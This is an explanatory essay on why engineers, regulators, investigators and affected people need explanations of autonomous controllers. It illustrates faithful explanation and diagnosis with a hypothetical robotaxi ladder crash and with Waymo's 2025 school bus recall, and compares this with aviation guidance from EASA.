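# Why people need to understand autonomous controllers: finding faults, earning trust and answering for decisions

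## Autonomous controllers and what it means to understand one

An autonomous controller is software that repeatedly reads the state of a system and chooses an action without a person approving each one. Examples include the software that drives a robotaxi and the software that adjusts a data centre's cooling. ACAS X, a system carried on aircraft, detects nearby aircraft and recommends manoeuvres to the pilots (Stanford University, 2025). In that form it is a borderline case, because a pilot still flies the manoeuvre.

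Some of these controllers are now part of daily life. Waymo had opened its driverless robotaxi service in 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Software decided when to brake on every one of those rides. Many researchers believe people need to understand how such software makes decisions, not just test it.

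### The control loop

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a ladder lies across its lane, 25 metres ahead. The car's sensors observe the distance to the ladder, the car's own speed and the positions of other vehicles. The policy, which is the rule by which a controller maps observations to actions, turns this observation into a braking command. The brakes respond, leaving the car a little slower and a little closer to the ladder. The sensors read this new state, and the loop starts again. At ten rounds a second, the car covers at most 1.5 metres between decisions. The right braking command is useless if it comes too late. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) says that the onboard computer has to work with low and predictable delay.

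*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the usual notation. A policy π either assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a, or gives a probability for each possible action, π(a|s). A transition function p gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The controller often has only partial information about the state, for example when a van hides the ladder. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a reward function R(s, a) that gives each action a numerical score. An engineer might set a large penalty for a collision and a small one for harsh braking. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the whole approach to the ladder, so the best policy may include an action that scores poorly at the time.

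Software that classifies loan applications or photographs has no such loop, because the next input arrives whatever the last answer was. A car's next observation depends on what the car has just done, so a small error can build up. Stopping from 15 metres per second within 25 metres takes a steady deceleration of 4.5 metres per second squared. If a defect in the controller holds braking 10 per cent below that, the deceleration needed to stop in time rises to 5.0 after one second and 7.7 after two, which is close to what tyres can manage on a dry road. With no correction, the car hits the ladder at about 17 km/h, nearly a third of its original speed.

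Feedback can also reduce the error. A controller that recalculates the necessary braking from each new reading will brake harder as the gap closes and make up most of the shortfall. Whether an error shrinks or grows depends on both the policy and the vehicle, so it can't be determined by examining a single decision alone.

Feedback also complicates explanation. A common technique is to train a surrogate, a simpler and readable model that imitates the controller, and then to read the surrogate. The usual check compares the two models' outputs for the same inputs. In *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, Yin, Lam and Watson (2026) point out that this check may miss differences in behaviour that arise under feedback. They also let the controller and the surrogate each run the system from the same starting state, and measure how far the two trajectories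 drift apart.

### Rules, plans, learned policies and mixtures

The oldest way to build a controller is to write the rules by hand. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) use a simplified aircraft autopilot as their example. One rule raises the nose whenever it sinks, and another rolls the aircraft slightly to the right whenever it banks left. The rules of real autopilots are more complicated, but a person can still trace each action back to the condition that triggered it. For the car, a rule might be to brake whenever the gap is less than the stopping distance plus five metres.

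Other controllers optimise a plan. They compare possible courses of action, such as stopping in the lane or steering round the ladder, and pick the one that scores best on objectives that people chose. *Towards Explainability in Modular Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2022) lists typical objectives for a self-driving car, such as keeping away from obstacles, going fast and limiting sideways acceleration. Anyone can read the objectives, but the calculation is harder to follow. Yin and colleagues note that even mathematically rigorous controllers can baffle the engineers and operators who work with them, so opacity is not limited to neural networks.

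Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, studied two air traffic control programs that issue clearances, which are instructions to change height or heading. Hawk follows rules and does not plan beyond the next clearance, while Falcon optimises the plans of many aircraft jointly. Both ran in simulation.

A learned controller gets its policy, usually a neural network, from training. Rudner and Toner object to calling such networks "black boxes", because researchers can inspect every number inside one. The difficulty is connecting millions or billions of numbers to things people care about, such as a ladder. In road vehicles, the purest version is the "end-to-end" network, which turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing systems of this type, according to Axios' *Waymo says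 there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Researchers have also used neural networks to control quadcopters that follow trails and underwater robots that dock. In air traffic control, learned policies are at an earlier stage. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes a simplified test problem in which the program adjusts an aircraft's speed and heading, and names lack of transparency as a limit on real use.

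Many vehicles combine several of these methods. *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* (Winikoff, 2024) sketches a car with three modules: one for sensing and continuous control, one with rules for common situations, and a planner for unusual ones. The planner puts pedestrians first, then occupied vehicles, then property. If a decision not to stop passes through all three modules, an explanation of only one of them is incomplete.

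Waymo's cars, the clearest case of wide deployment in 2026, use a different mixture. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes learned components that pass each other embeddings, lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader, but also produce readable descriptions of objects and road layout. A learned model proposes a trajectory, and a separate onboard layer checks it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has a commercial reason to argue this, since a higher bar favours the company with the longest record. Axios considers the debate unsettled.

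### Terms for understanding a controller

Interpretability is how well a person can follow how a controller turns inputs into actions. Explainability is how well someone can account for a controller's behaviour to a particular person for a particular purpose. The braking rule with the five-metre margin is highly interpretable. A large network is not, but an engineer may still be able to give a passenger an accurate and useful explanation of why the car stopped. Saulières makes a related distinction between policies that are readable by design and explanations that researchers produce after training.

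Researchers do not keep to these meanings. Rudner and Toner treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. Zheng and colleagues adopt an older proposal in which explainability is a trade-off between interpretability (describing a system's internals so that people understand them) and completeness (describing its operation accurately). Procter and colleagues tie explainability to *how* a program makes a decision and interpretability to *why*. They tested explainability by showing which aircraft constrained a plan, and interpretability largely by showing the plan itself. Two teams that report better "interpretability" may therefore have measured quite different things.

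Suppose the car stops short of the ladder and an engineer asks why. A local explanation accounts for that one decision by identifying the ladder as the reason the car braked. A global explanation describes the whole policy, which is to brake for any solid object in the car's path and to start braking earlier the faster the car is going.

Both accounts could be wrong. Perhaps the network was responding to the brake lights of a car in the next lane, whose driver had spotted the ladder. "It braked for the ladder" would then be plausible but not faithful, because a faithful explanation gives the actual cause of the controller's behaviour. A counterfactual, a statement of what the controller would have done if a given input or component had been different, can show which explanation is faithful. The engineer reruns the scene in simulation with the ladder in place and the neighbouring car gone,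 and checks whether the controller still brakes.

If it does not, the controller has a fault, a defect that can produce wrong behaviour. Nobody has complained, because the car stopped, but an empty road would be enough to trigger the fault. A fault that has not yet shown itself in testing or use is called a hidden vulnerability, whether chance or an attacker would trigger it.

Suppose that happens, and the car hits a ladder at night with no other traffic nearby. A diagnosis explains what in the controller caused the behaviour, precisely enough to guide a repair. Here, it might be that the network's braking output depends on nearby brake lights and hardly at all on low objects, because the training data rarely contained one without the other. Saying only that the car failed to detect the ladder would be true, but nobody could work out from that what to change.

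An explanation that helps engineers reproduce a failure may not show them how to prevent it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two uses in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. They removed obstacles from a simulated track and reran a car with a neural controller to see when it still crashed. In their illustration, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash. Removing obstacle 3 does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together does change the outcome. The method does not use the controller's internal workings, so an engineer can learn from it which parts of the scene mattered, but not which part of the software to repair.

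A justification is an account of whether a decision was acceptable by a standard such as a law or a duty of care. Finding or ruling out a fault does not settle whether the decision was acceptable. The car that stopped because of the brake lights behaved acceptably even though it had a fault. A car that hits the ladder because braking hard would have endangered a motorcyclist behind it may have no fault, and its conduct may still be defensible. Guidance from the University of York on assuring such systems lists "explain to justify" and "explain to correct" as separate reasons for wanting explanations.

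Winikoff imagines a case that involves both diagnosing a fault and justifying a decision. A self-driving car hits a pedestrian, and an investigator asks it why it did not stop. The car answers that another car was close behind and no alternative manoeuvre was possible, which sounds like a justification. Further questions reveal that the image-processing module had not classified the pedestrian as human, because packages hid much of the person's body. The car had therefore prioritised avoiding the vehicles around it. The investigator can now begin to diagnose the fault, and the first answer seems a much weaker justification.

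### The claim and the case for testing alone

The argument for understanding controllers contains three claims, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others. The first is that engineers who understand a controller's logic can trace a known failure to its cause. The second is that understanding helps them find hidden vulnerabilities, and the third is that it gives other people grounds for trust.

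Yin and colleagues assert the first and third, calling explainability essential for debugging and trusting complex controllers. *Beyond Value* (2022), a paper on testing controllers that plan ahead, gives the reasoning for the second. These controllers rely on a model of their surroundings, and a systematic error in that model can go unnoticed during evaluation and cause rare, serious failures after release. One way to catch the error earlier is to have people examine explanations of the controller's decisions. On the third, Omeiza and Kunze's guidance for the car industry, *Explainability*, calls explanations key to building trust in autonomous vehicles. The useful goal, however, is calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible, meaning that people rely on a controller only as far as it is reliable in the situation at hand. For example, a safety driver who relaxes on an empty road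 in the car with the brake-light fault trusts it too much.

The rival view is that thorough testing is enough. It relies mainly on black-box testing, which means running a controller and judging it only by its behaviour. Such testing can be much more thorough than driving a vehicle and waiting for something to go wrong. The Stanford AI Lab describes a method in which an adversary tries to make the system fail by disturbing a simulated environment through sensor noise, weather or the behaviour of other road users. NIST, the American standards agency, describes another approach, covering all relevant combinations of input values. *Beyond Explainability* (2025) applies this view to policy. It proposes validation before and after release, independent audits, common standards and liability incentives, and argues that validation can improve safety and public trust even where explanations are limited.

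Waymo's record is the kind of evidence this view relies on. The company reported in December 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports a total of more than 200 million driverless miles. People can use these figures without interpreting a neural network. The figures are strong evidence about average safety but weaker evidence about rare faults. A fault that needs a coincidence occurring on average once in 300 million miles has about an even chance of not appearing in 200 million. Also, earlier versions of the software drove many of those miles.

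A search in simulation could expose the brake-light fault without anyone understanding the network, but only if somebody thought to vary the traffic in the next lane. A faithful explanation would suggest that test, whereas an unfaithful one would point to the ladder and give the engineers a reason to stop looking. The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. NIST counts explainability as part of verification and validation, and Penguin Random House's description of the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* lists it alongside failure search and runtime monitoring. The camps mainly disagree about whether an hour spent understanding a controller turns up faults, repairs or grounds for reliance that another hour of testing would have missed.

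## Deciding who needs an explanation and what it must do

Suppose the car with the brake-light fault hits the ladder at night and a passenger hurts her neck. An engineer must decide what to change in the software, the company's fleet manager whether the other cars may go out the next night, and the passenger whether to make a claim. All three may ask why the car hit the ladder, but an answer that helps one may be useless to the others. The first task is therefore to identify who needs an explanation, what they must decide and what explanation would help them decide it.

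Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, report a definition that makes explanation depend on its audience. A representation of some information is an explanation of X for a group G if and only if any representative member of G who takes it in comes to understand X. Their example is a satnav that directs a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction to avoid an accident. The log of traffic messages would explain this to an engineer, but an ordinary driver would need a symbol on the map or a line of text. A system is therefore explainable only to a particular group and on a particular question.

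The working group behind the definition left it to psychologists to settle what counts as understanding. That leaves a practical gap, since a passenger can feel that she understands a crash after hearing a plausible but false account of it. The satnav example is also easy because the engineer and the driver need the same information in different forms, whereas after a crash people often need different information.

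### The people and their decisions

Engineers decide what to change, and later whether the change worked. Ward says in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the University of York, that developers mostly need global explanations, because they want to predict when a system will misbehave, and need local ones for unusual cases. In the ladder crash, the engineer can start from the log of one bad decision, but to make the repair, they need to know how the policy treats low objects in general. Ward also lists things to explain that few passengers would ask about, such as the learning algorithm and whether parts of the model correspond to human concepts.

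Safety assessors decide whether the evidence justifies putting a controller into service, and under what conditions. They will not repair it, but an explanation can change how much weight they give a test result. If braking depends on other cars' brake lights, ten thousand successful tests in busy traffic are little evidence that the controller will brake safely on an empty road. Ward contrasts projects that must explain accidents afterwards, for legal reasons, with projects in which no accident is permissible and people must be able to predict the system's behaviour. Assessors need explanations that help them predict what the controller will do.

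Operators include the safety driver or pilot who can take over and the company that runs the fleet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes suitable timing and a suitable level of detail in its definition of explainability. A safety driver, for example, may have two seconds to decide whether to take over. In that time, a warning that the car has not recognised the object ahead is useful, but a picture of the network's internal activity is not. The fleet manager has until the next evening. Knowing that the car failed on an unlit, empty road is enough to keep the fleet off such roads, even before anyone has found the fault.

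Regulators decide whether a fleet may keep running and what to demand of every manufacturer. The explanation they need depends partly on what they can check. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, suggests that an authority ask what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence it needs, and which parts require an independent assessment. An authority with no machine-learning specialists gains little from a detailed account of a network unless somebody independent can confirm that the account is accurate.

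Accident investigators have to reconstruct what happened and recommend how to prevent it from happening again. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) retells the "Molly problem", which the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, uses to illustrate how hard this can be. A young girl named Molly is crossing a road alone when a self-driving car with nobody inside hits her, and there are no eyewitnesses. Investigators have no driver to interview, so apart from physical traces they depend heavily on the car's own records. Omeiza and colleagues argue that an explanation should give investigators the vehicle's observations and the road rules and signs it acted on.

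Affected people include pedestrians such as Molly as well as passengers. Omeiza and colleagues put both in one class with the rest of society, but only passengers chose to use the car. A passenger may want an explanation to decide whether to ride again, and either may want one to contest what the car did. Omeiza and colleagues would let passengers ask for an explanation on the spot, and not only after crashes, because a car can also treat people unfairly without hitting anyone.

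Lawyers and insurers decide whether there is a case, against whom, and what to settle for. Omeiza and colleagues class insurers with regulators. Both examine the car from outside, but an insurer has to work out who pays for one crash, while a regulator has to consider the whole fleet. A lawyer also needs an account that will hold up when the other side challenges it. Several parties contribute to a car's perception, planning and control, and Omeiza and colleagues warn that this can leave no one clearly responsible. A lawyer may therefore care more about which firm supplied the faulty component than about how the fault occurred.

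### Knowledge and goals instead of job titles

A list of professions is a convenient start, but it can mislead. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) points out that a doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model but need different explanations. An auditor may want as much detail as an engineer but know less about machine learning. Ranking people from novice to expert does not solve this, because someone can be an expert in one subject and a novice in another.

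Suresh and colleagues therefore describe what a person knows separately from what that person needs. They distinguish formal knowledge (textbook theory), instrumental knowledge (how to use the tools) and personal knowledge (lived experience and values). A person may have any of these kinds of knowledge about machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social and physical setting. A lorry driver who works nights may know nothing about neural networks but a lot about where loads fall off vans, so she could find the ladder problem before the engineers do. Suresh and colleagues also point out that, in debugging generally, people other than developers can find errors, and that those errors often don't directly affect the developers.

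They sort needs into three levels. Two long-term goals, understanding a model and trusting it, lie behind nearly everything they read. Below these are seven objectives:

- debugging or improving the model
- checking that it complies with standards
- deciding how to act on its output
- justifying actions that its output influenced
- finding out how it uses one's data
- learning about the field
- contesting a decision

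The lowest level consists of tasks, such as judging whether one output is reliable or detecting mistaken and arbitrary behaviour. The same task can serve several objectives. An engineer who wants to repair the car and a passenger who wants to contest its behaviour both need someone to establish that it braked too late.

Suresh and colleagues applied the scheme to 58 papers about interpretability systems or their users. They found people with instrumental knowledge of machine learning in 23 of the papers, people with formal knowledge of it in 15, and people with personal knowledge of it, such as a feel for how a network behaves, in only 2. The exercise shows that the categories can describe existing research, but not that a team using them will produce better explanations. The scheme also fits some controllers better than others. "Deciding how to act on the output" describes a pilot who receives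 a collision warning from ACAS X, but a robotaxi passenger receives no output to weigh because the car has already braked or failed to brake.

There is some evidence on who uses explanations, though it is old for this field. Bhatt and colleagues (2020) held semi-structured interviews and grouped stakeholders into executives, machine-learning engineers, end users and others. According to Suresh and colleagues' summary, many organisations wanted to give users insight into their systems, but only their own developers were using explanation methods. The developers looked for places where a model's logic clashed with their expectations, and used what they found to guide improvements.

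Other people wanted explanations too. Suresh and colleagues also cite interviews in which hospital clinicians wanted to justify decisions to patients and colleagues, and a bank's head of AI described having to justify credit decisions to customers. They suggest that the mismatch arose partly because researchers often designed methods without naming a user, and the results made most sense to people like themselves. These interviews covered machine learning in general, so they are only indirect evidence about robotaxis or aircraft. They show that engineers found explanations worth using for debugging, but not that the explanations led to repairs that testing would have missed.

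### Diagnosis and justification compared

The ladder crash shows how much the engineer's need for an explanation can differ from the passenger's. If the car was again travelling at 54 km/h, began to brake only 10 metres from the ladder and slowed at 7 metres per second squared, it hit the ladder at about 33 km/h.

| | Engineer's diagnosis | Affected person's justification |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What in the controller made it brake late, and what should we change? | Was it acceptable for the car to do this, and if not, who answers for it? |
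| One decision or the whole policy | Starts with one decision, but has to cover every situation that triggers the fault | Concerns one decision, which it measures against a general standard |
| Timing | Before release, or after a failure; can take as long as the repair can wait | After the decision, and soon enough to complain or claim |
| Standard of truth | Must report what really drove the controller; reruns and repairs test it | Must get the disputed facts right and also argue soundly from a standard |
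| Access to the system | Software, training data, logs and simulator | Usually only what somebody else discloses |
| Cost of a wrong answer | The fault stays in every car that runs the policy | An injured person loses a fair claim, or a blameless person takes the blame |

The two questions can have different true answers. If the car had been travelling at 42 km/h and had begun braking at the same point, it would have stopped just short of the ladder. The passenger can use that counterfactual to question why the car was doing 54 km/h on an unlit road, but it doesn't reveal the brake-light fault. An engineer who relied on it might lower the night-time speed limit and leave the fault in place, where it could cause a crash on a faster road. Suresh and colleagues treat counterfactuals as one possible way to carry out a task, and how suitable they are depends on the person's knowledge and objective.

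An explanation that helps the engineer may also fail to answer the passenger's question. Suppose the engineer correctly traces the crash to the brake-light fault and the gap in the training data behind it. The company knows what data to collect, but the passenger still does not know whether anyone breached a duty. That depends on what a careful developer would have tested and what this one already knew. If a simulation had exposed the fault six months earlier and nobody acted, the diagnosis would be the same but the company's position would be much worse. Omeiza and colleagues adopt a definition that fits this case, in which accountability is the ability to determine whether a decision met procedural and substantive standards, and to hold someone responsible if it did not. A diagnosis provides some of the facts needed for that judgement, but it does not establish which standards the decision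 had to meet.

The engineer and the passenger need explanations of different scope because they will use them differently. The engineer has to generalise, since a repair that works only for this ladder on this road is useless. The passenger needs an account of the one event that hurt her. Ward likewise assigns local explanations to end users. The passenger's lawyer may still have to ask about the whole policy. If the company calls the crash a freak event, the best reply is evidence that its cars generally brake late for low objects.

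Engineers and passengers need explanations at different times. Engineers can look for faults before release, and after a crash they can take months over a difficult one if the cars are off the road. A passenger can contest a decision only after the car has made it, and she may face a deadline for doing so. By then it is too late to record what the sensors saw. Omeiza and colleagues note that America's National Transportation Safety Board has called for efficient event recording in autonomous vehicles, and they believe such recording could support faithful explanations after an accident.

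Engineers looking for a fault can start with a wrong explanation. They can guess that the camera was dirty, test the guess and try another if it fails, but the final diagnosis has to survive a rerun or a repair. A justification has to get the facts right and appeal to a standard that others recognise. "The car ignored the ladder because it had rarely seen one without brake lights nearby" could accurately explain the car's behaviour without justifying it.

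An engineer whose own tools produced the explanation can check it directly by removing the neighbouring car from a simulated scene and watching what the controller does. The passenger cannot run this test, and the company that can has an interest in the result. She therefore needs somebody independent to check the explanation, even if it is true.

Wrong diagnoses and wrong justifications are both harmful, but a wrong diagnosis is more likely to be discovered. It leaves every car with the same software at risk, but the failure is likely to recur and reveal the mistake. A passenger who accepts a wrong explanation that her crash was unavoidable may never learn otherwise.

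### How official guidance separates the needs

Aviation has the most developed official guidance on these questions. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper on artificial intelligence (EASA, 2024) covers machine-learning systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that take decisions automatically under human oversight (Level 2). It names four groups who need explanations: those who develop a system; those who approve it; those who work with it, such as pilots and air traffic controllers; and those who analyse afterwards what it did, such as maintenance staff and safety investigators.

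EASA then defines two kinds of explainability for the four groups. Developers, certifiers and investigators all want a detailed view of how the system works inside, so they share "development and post-operations" explainability. Pilots and controllers need "operational" explainability, which helps them understand and anticipate the system's behaviour while they work. EASA groups people by need, much as Suresh and colleagues recommend, and so puts investigators and developers together although their jobs are quite different.

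Several of the paper's objectives turn this into work for the applicant, the company seeking approval:

- It should list everyone other than end users who needs an explanation, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise.
- It should describe what each of them needs, and choose methods that explain the model as a whole, its individual outputs or both.
- The system should indicate how confident it is in its output.
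- It should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions for which its performance is guaranteed.

Such a monitor might have flagged the ladder scene as unusual, provided the engineers had defined those conditions in enough detail to tell busy roads from empty ones.

EASA treats explanation as an addition to testing, not a replacement for it. It calls evidence of sound training and performance a prerequisite, and considers explainability impractical without that evidence. It adds separate objectives for explanation because it accepts that this evidence may not make a complex neural network transparent enough.

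EASA's guidance on recording comes closest to serving both diagnosis and justification. EASA wants enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident, and to identify when communication between the system and its user had degraded. Engineers could replay the recorded inputs through the policy and vary them, and a court could use the record to establish the facts. The record alone does not show which input drove which output, so someone still has to diagnose the fault.

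EASA's paper, however, covers only official safety investigations, which aim to prevent future accidents and do not establish individual responsibility. It mentions judicial investigations but does not cover them, and passengers, people on the ground and lawyers are not among its four groups. There is good reason to keep the two kinds of investigation separate, because people may speak more freely to an investigator who is not looking for someone to blame. But a company could meet all these objectives and still have no explanation prepared for an injured person.

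Issue 02 is guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of Issue 03, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation" (Level 3), where the human user may be absent. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), it keeps the division between operational and development explainability.

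The new level makes justification harder to leave out. For Levels 1 and 2, EASA considers accountability unchanged from current practice. For advanced automation, its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities says they should ask who remains responsible for a decision.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. In Issue 02, EASA aims only to open the black box "as much as practicable". The association has reason to ask for more, both because pilots have to fly with these systems and because they may lose work to them. EASA told Halldale that it does not currently permit certified systems to keep learning in operation, and that updates must go through a documented process. This should help investigators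 whichever view prevails, because they can examine the same version of a policy that was running when an accident happened.

Omeiza and colleagues knew of no explainability standard for autonomous driving when they surveyed the field in 2021. IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers autonomous systems in general. It sets separate levels of transparency for different groups, including users, the wider public, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers.

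## Tracing a failure on the road to its cause

Engineers who investigate a known failure have an advantage over engineers looking for hidden vulnerabilities, because they already have one situation in which the controller went wrong. They can work backwards from it. For a robotaxi, the procedure has eight steps:

1. Preserve the logs before anything overwrites them, and keep a copy of the exact software that was running.
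2. Replay the event in simulation and check that the failure happens again.
3. Locate the module (perception, prediction, planning or control) whose output first went wrong.
4. Change one thing at a time and note which changes make the failure disappear.
5. State the cause precisely enough that evidence could prove it wrong.
6. Predict other situations in which that cause should produce a failure, and test them.
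7. Repair the software and rerun the old failures.
8. Watch the fleet to see whether the failure returns.

A company can also stop a failure without knowing its cause, by going back to the last version of the software that worked. This is often a sensible stopgap, but it discards every improvement in the newer version, and the fault may return with the next release. Engineers who know the cause can make a narrower repair, and they know where else to look for similar faults.

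Waymo's trouble with school buses shows most of these steps in a working fleet. It also shows that a company can find and fix a cause and still have more incidents that look the same.

### The school bus recall

Every American state requires drivers to stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The stop arm is a hinged sign that swings out from the driver's side. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta passed a bus that was letting children off. A media report of the incident led the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to open an investigation on 17 October.

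According to the opening notice, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to the children, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA had only this one incident on file, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had probably been others.

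Waymo had also noticed that its cars were passing buses with extended stop arms more often than before. In October its engineers traced some of these events to a cause, which the company described in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The fault involved two parts of the software. One was a feature that keeps the car from impeding priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. It had been there for some time without causing this behaviour. The other was the method for predicting what other road users intend, which Waymo changed in its August 2025 release. With the new predictions, a car that had yielded to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of that bus, or of another priority vehicle, and set off again to clear the path. That would be right if the bus were waiting to pull out, but not if it were picking up or dropping off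 children.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method; most of the fleet gets it in mid-September |
| 22 September | In the first event that Waymo later attributed to the fault, a car slows to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus, then continues before the stop arm retracts |
| October | Engineers identify the cause and write a correction |
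| 30 October | A company safety committee decides to issue the correction outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the cars in stages |
| 2 December | The company's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. The first corrected cars were on the road 44 days after the first known event. The recall required no further work because Waymo owned every affected car and had already updated them all.

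The diagnosis in the filing allowed Waymo to make a narrow repair. Waymo kept both the yielding feature and the new prediction method, but changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. Comparing releases could have shown that the problem began with the August software, but not which of its changes to correct.

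If the diagnosis is right, the failure should occur only in cars that have already begun to yield, and only in software from the August release onwards. It could also occur when the priority vehicle is not the school bus, for example when a city bus is waiting behind the car. A car that never slowed for the school bus must have failed for some other reason. The Atlanta incident fits the pattern, since the car stopped first and was in front of the bus. It happened on the same day as the first event in Waymo's chronology, but Waymo did not say whether they were the same event.

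This account comes from Waymo itself, and it does not name the tools its engineers used to find the cause or describe the tests that confirmed it. The case is good evidence that a company can trace a fault in a large fleet and make a targeted repair, but it is not evidence for any particular method of explaining a controller.

An outsider who wants to check such an account needs detailed records. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), the regulator NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version in each incident and for video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it. The video was to be accompanied by renderings of the car's planned path and the paths it had predicted for other road users. NHTSA also asked for a short explanation of each decision, and for additional views of the software's workings if the renderings did not make the behaviour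 clear. Finally, it asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a number needed to turn a count of failures into a rate.

These records are useful only if the company hands them over in full. Cruise's first report to regulators about a 2023 crash, for example, left out that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian.

### Isolating an interaction by replay

According to Waymo, neither the yielding feature nor the new prediction method caused the failure alone. Engineers can easily misread such faults when they change one thing at a time. An invented example shows how a replay can isolate them.

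Engineers simulate each of 100 recorded encounters with stopped school buses four times, once for each combination of the old or new prediction method with the yielding feature on or off. A run counts as a failure if the car sets off before the stop arm retracts. The 12 failures below are unrelated to Waymo's 12 citations.

| | Yielding feature off | Yielding feature on |
|---|---|---|
| Old prediction method | 0 failures in 100 | 0 failures in 100 |
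| New prediction method | 0 failures in 100 | 12 failures in 100 |

Two engineers investigate the same failing software. One restores the old prediction method, sees the failures disappear and blames the new method. The other keeps the new method but switches off the yielding feature, also sees the failures disappear and blames the feature. Each is right that the failures would not have happened without the part they blame, but each has found only half the cause, because the failures depend on the new method and the feature together.

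The full table shows that the failure needs both parts. With the yielding feature off, the new prediction method adds no failures. With it on, the new method adds 12. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

(12 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 12 failures per 100 runs

If the effects of the two parts simply added together, the result would be zero.

A fault like this can easily get through testing before release. Engineers who tested the yielding feature when they wrote it would have used the old prediction method and found nothing wrong. Engineers who later measured how accurately the new method predicted traffic might have found it better than the old one. Only a test of the two together, in front of a stopped school bus, could reveal the problem. Even then, if the car failed in 12 per cent of such scenes, a test of 12 scenes would miss the fault about one time in five.

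Where the table shows zero failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, so the old software might occasionally have failed as well.

Two suspected changes are easy to test in every combination, but a real release may contain many more. Ten changes, each on or off, give 1,024 combinations, and testing each combination in 100 scenes takes 102,400 runs. Engineers can save time by testing only the 45 pairs, but they may then miss a fault that needs three changes at once. Understanding the software saves a lot of testing, because an engineer who knows that the yielding feature uses the predictions will test those two changes together first.

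A replay is reliable only until the simulated car does something the real car did not. After that, the simulator can only estimate how the bus driver and everyone else would have responded. Replay suits the school bus failure well because the mistake was the decision to set off, and everything before that decision was recorded. It would be harder to use replay to establish whether staying put would have caused a different accident behind the car.

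### Incidents after the repair

The Austin school district in Texas had counted more incidents than the 12 citations in Waymo's filing. On 24 November 2025, NHTSA emailed Waymo about 19 incidents the district had documented and asked whether the company had made a suitable fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). CBS News reported that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. Waymo's figure of 12 covers only the citations it linked to this one fault, and some of the others may have had different causes.

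Waymo believed the November update was enough. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company said its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, and it refused to suspend service around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. These incidents are weak evidence that the update was inadequate, because it took until 17 November to reach every car and some of the cars involved may still have been running the old version.

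An incident on 1 December is harder to explain that way. The district said a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*). Later that month, Waymo tested its software on the district's own buses, but the violations continued, and the district's total reached 24 by mid-January (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

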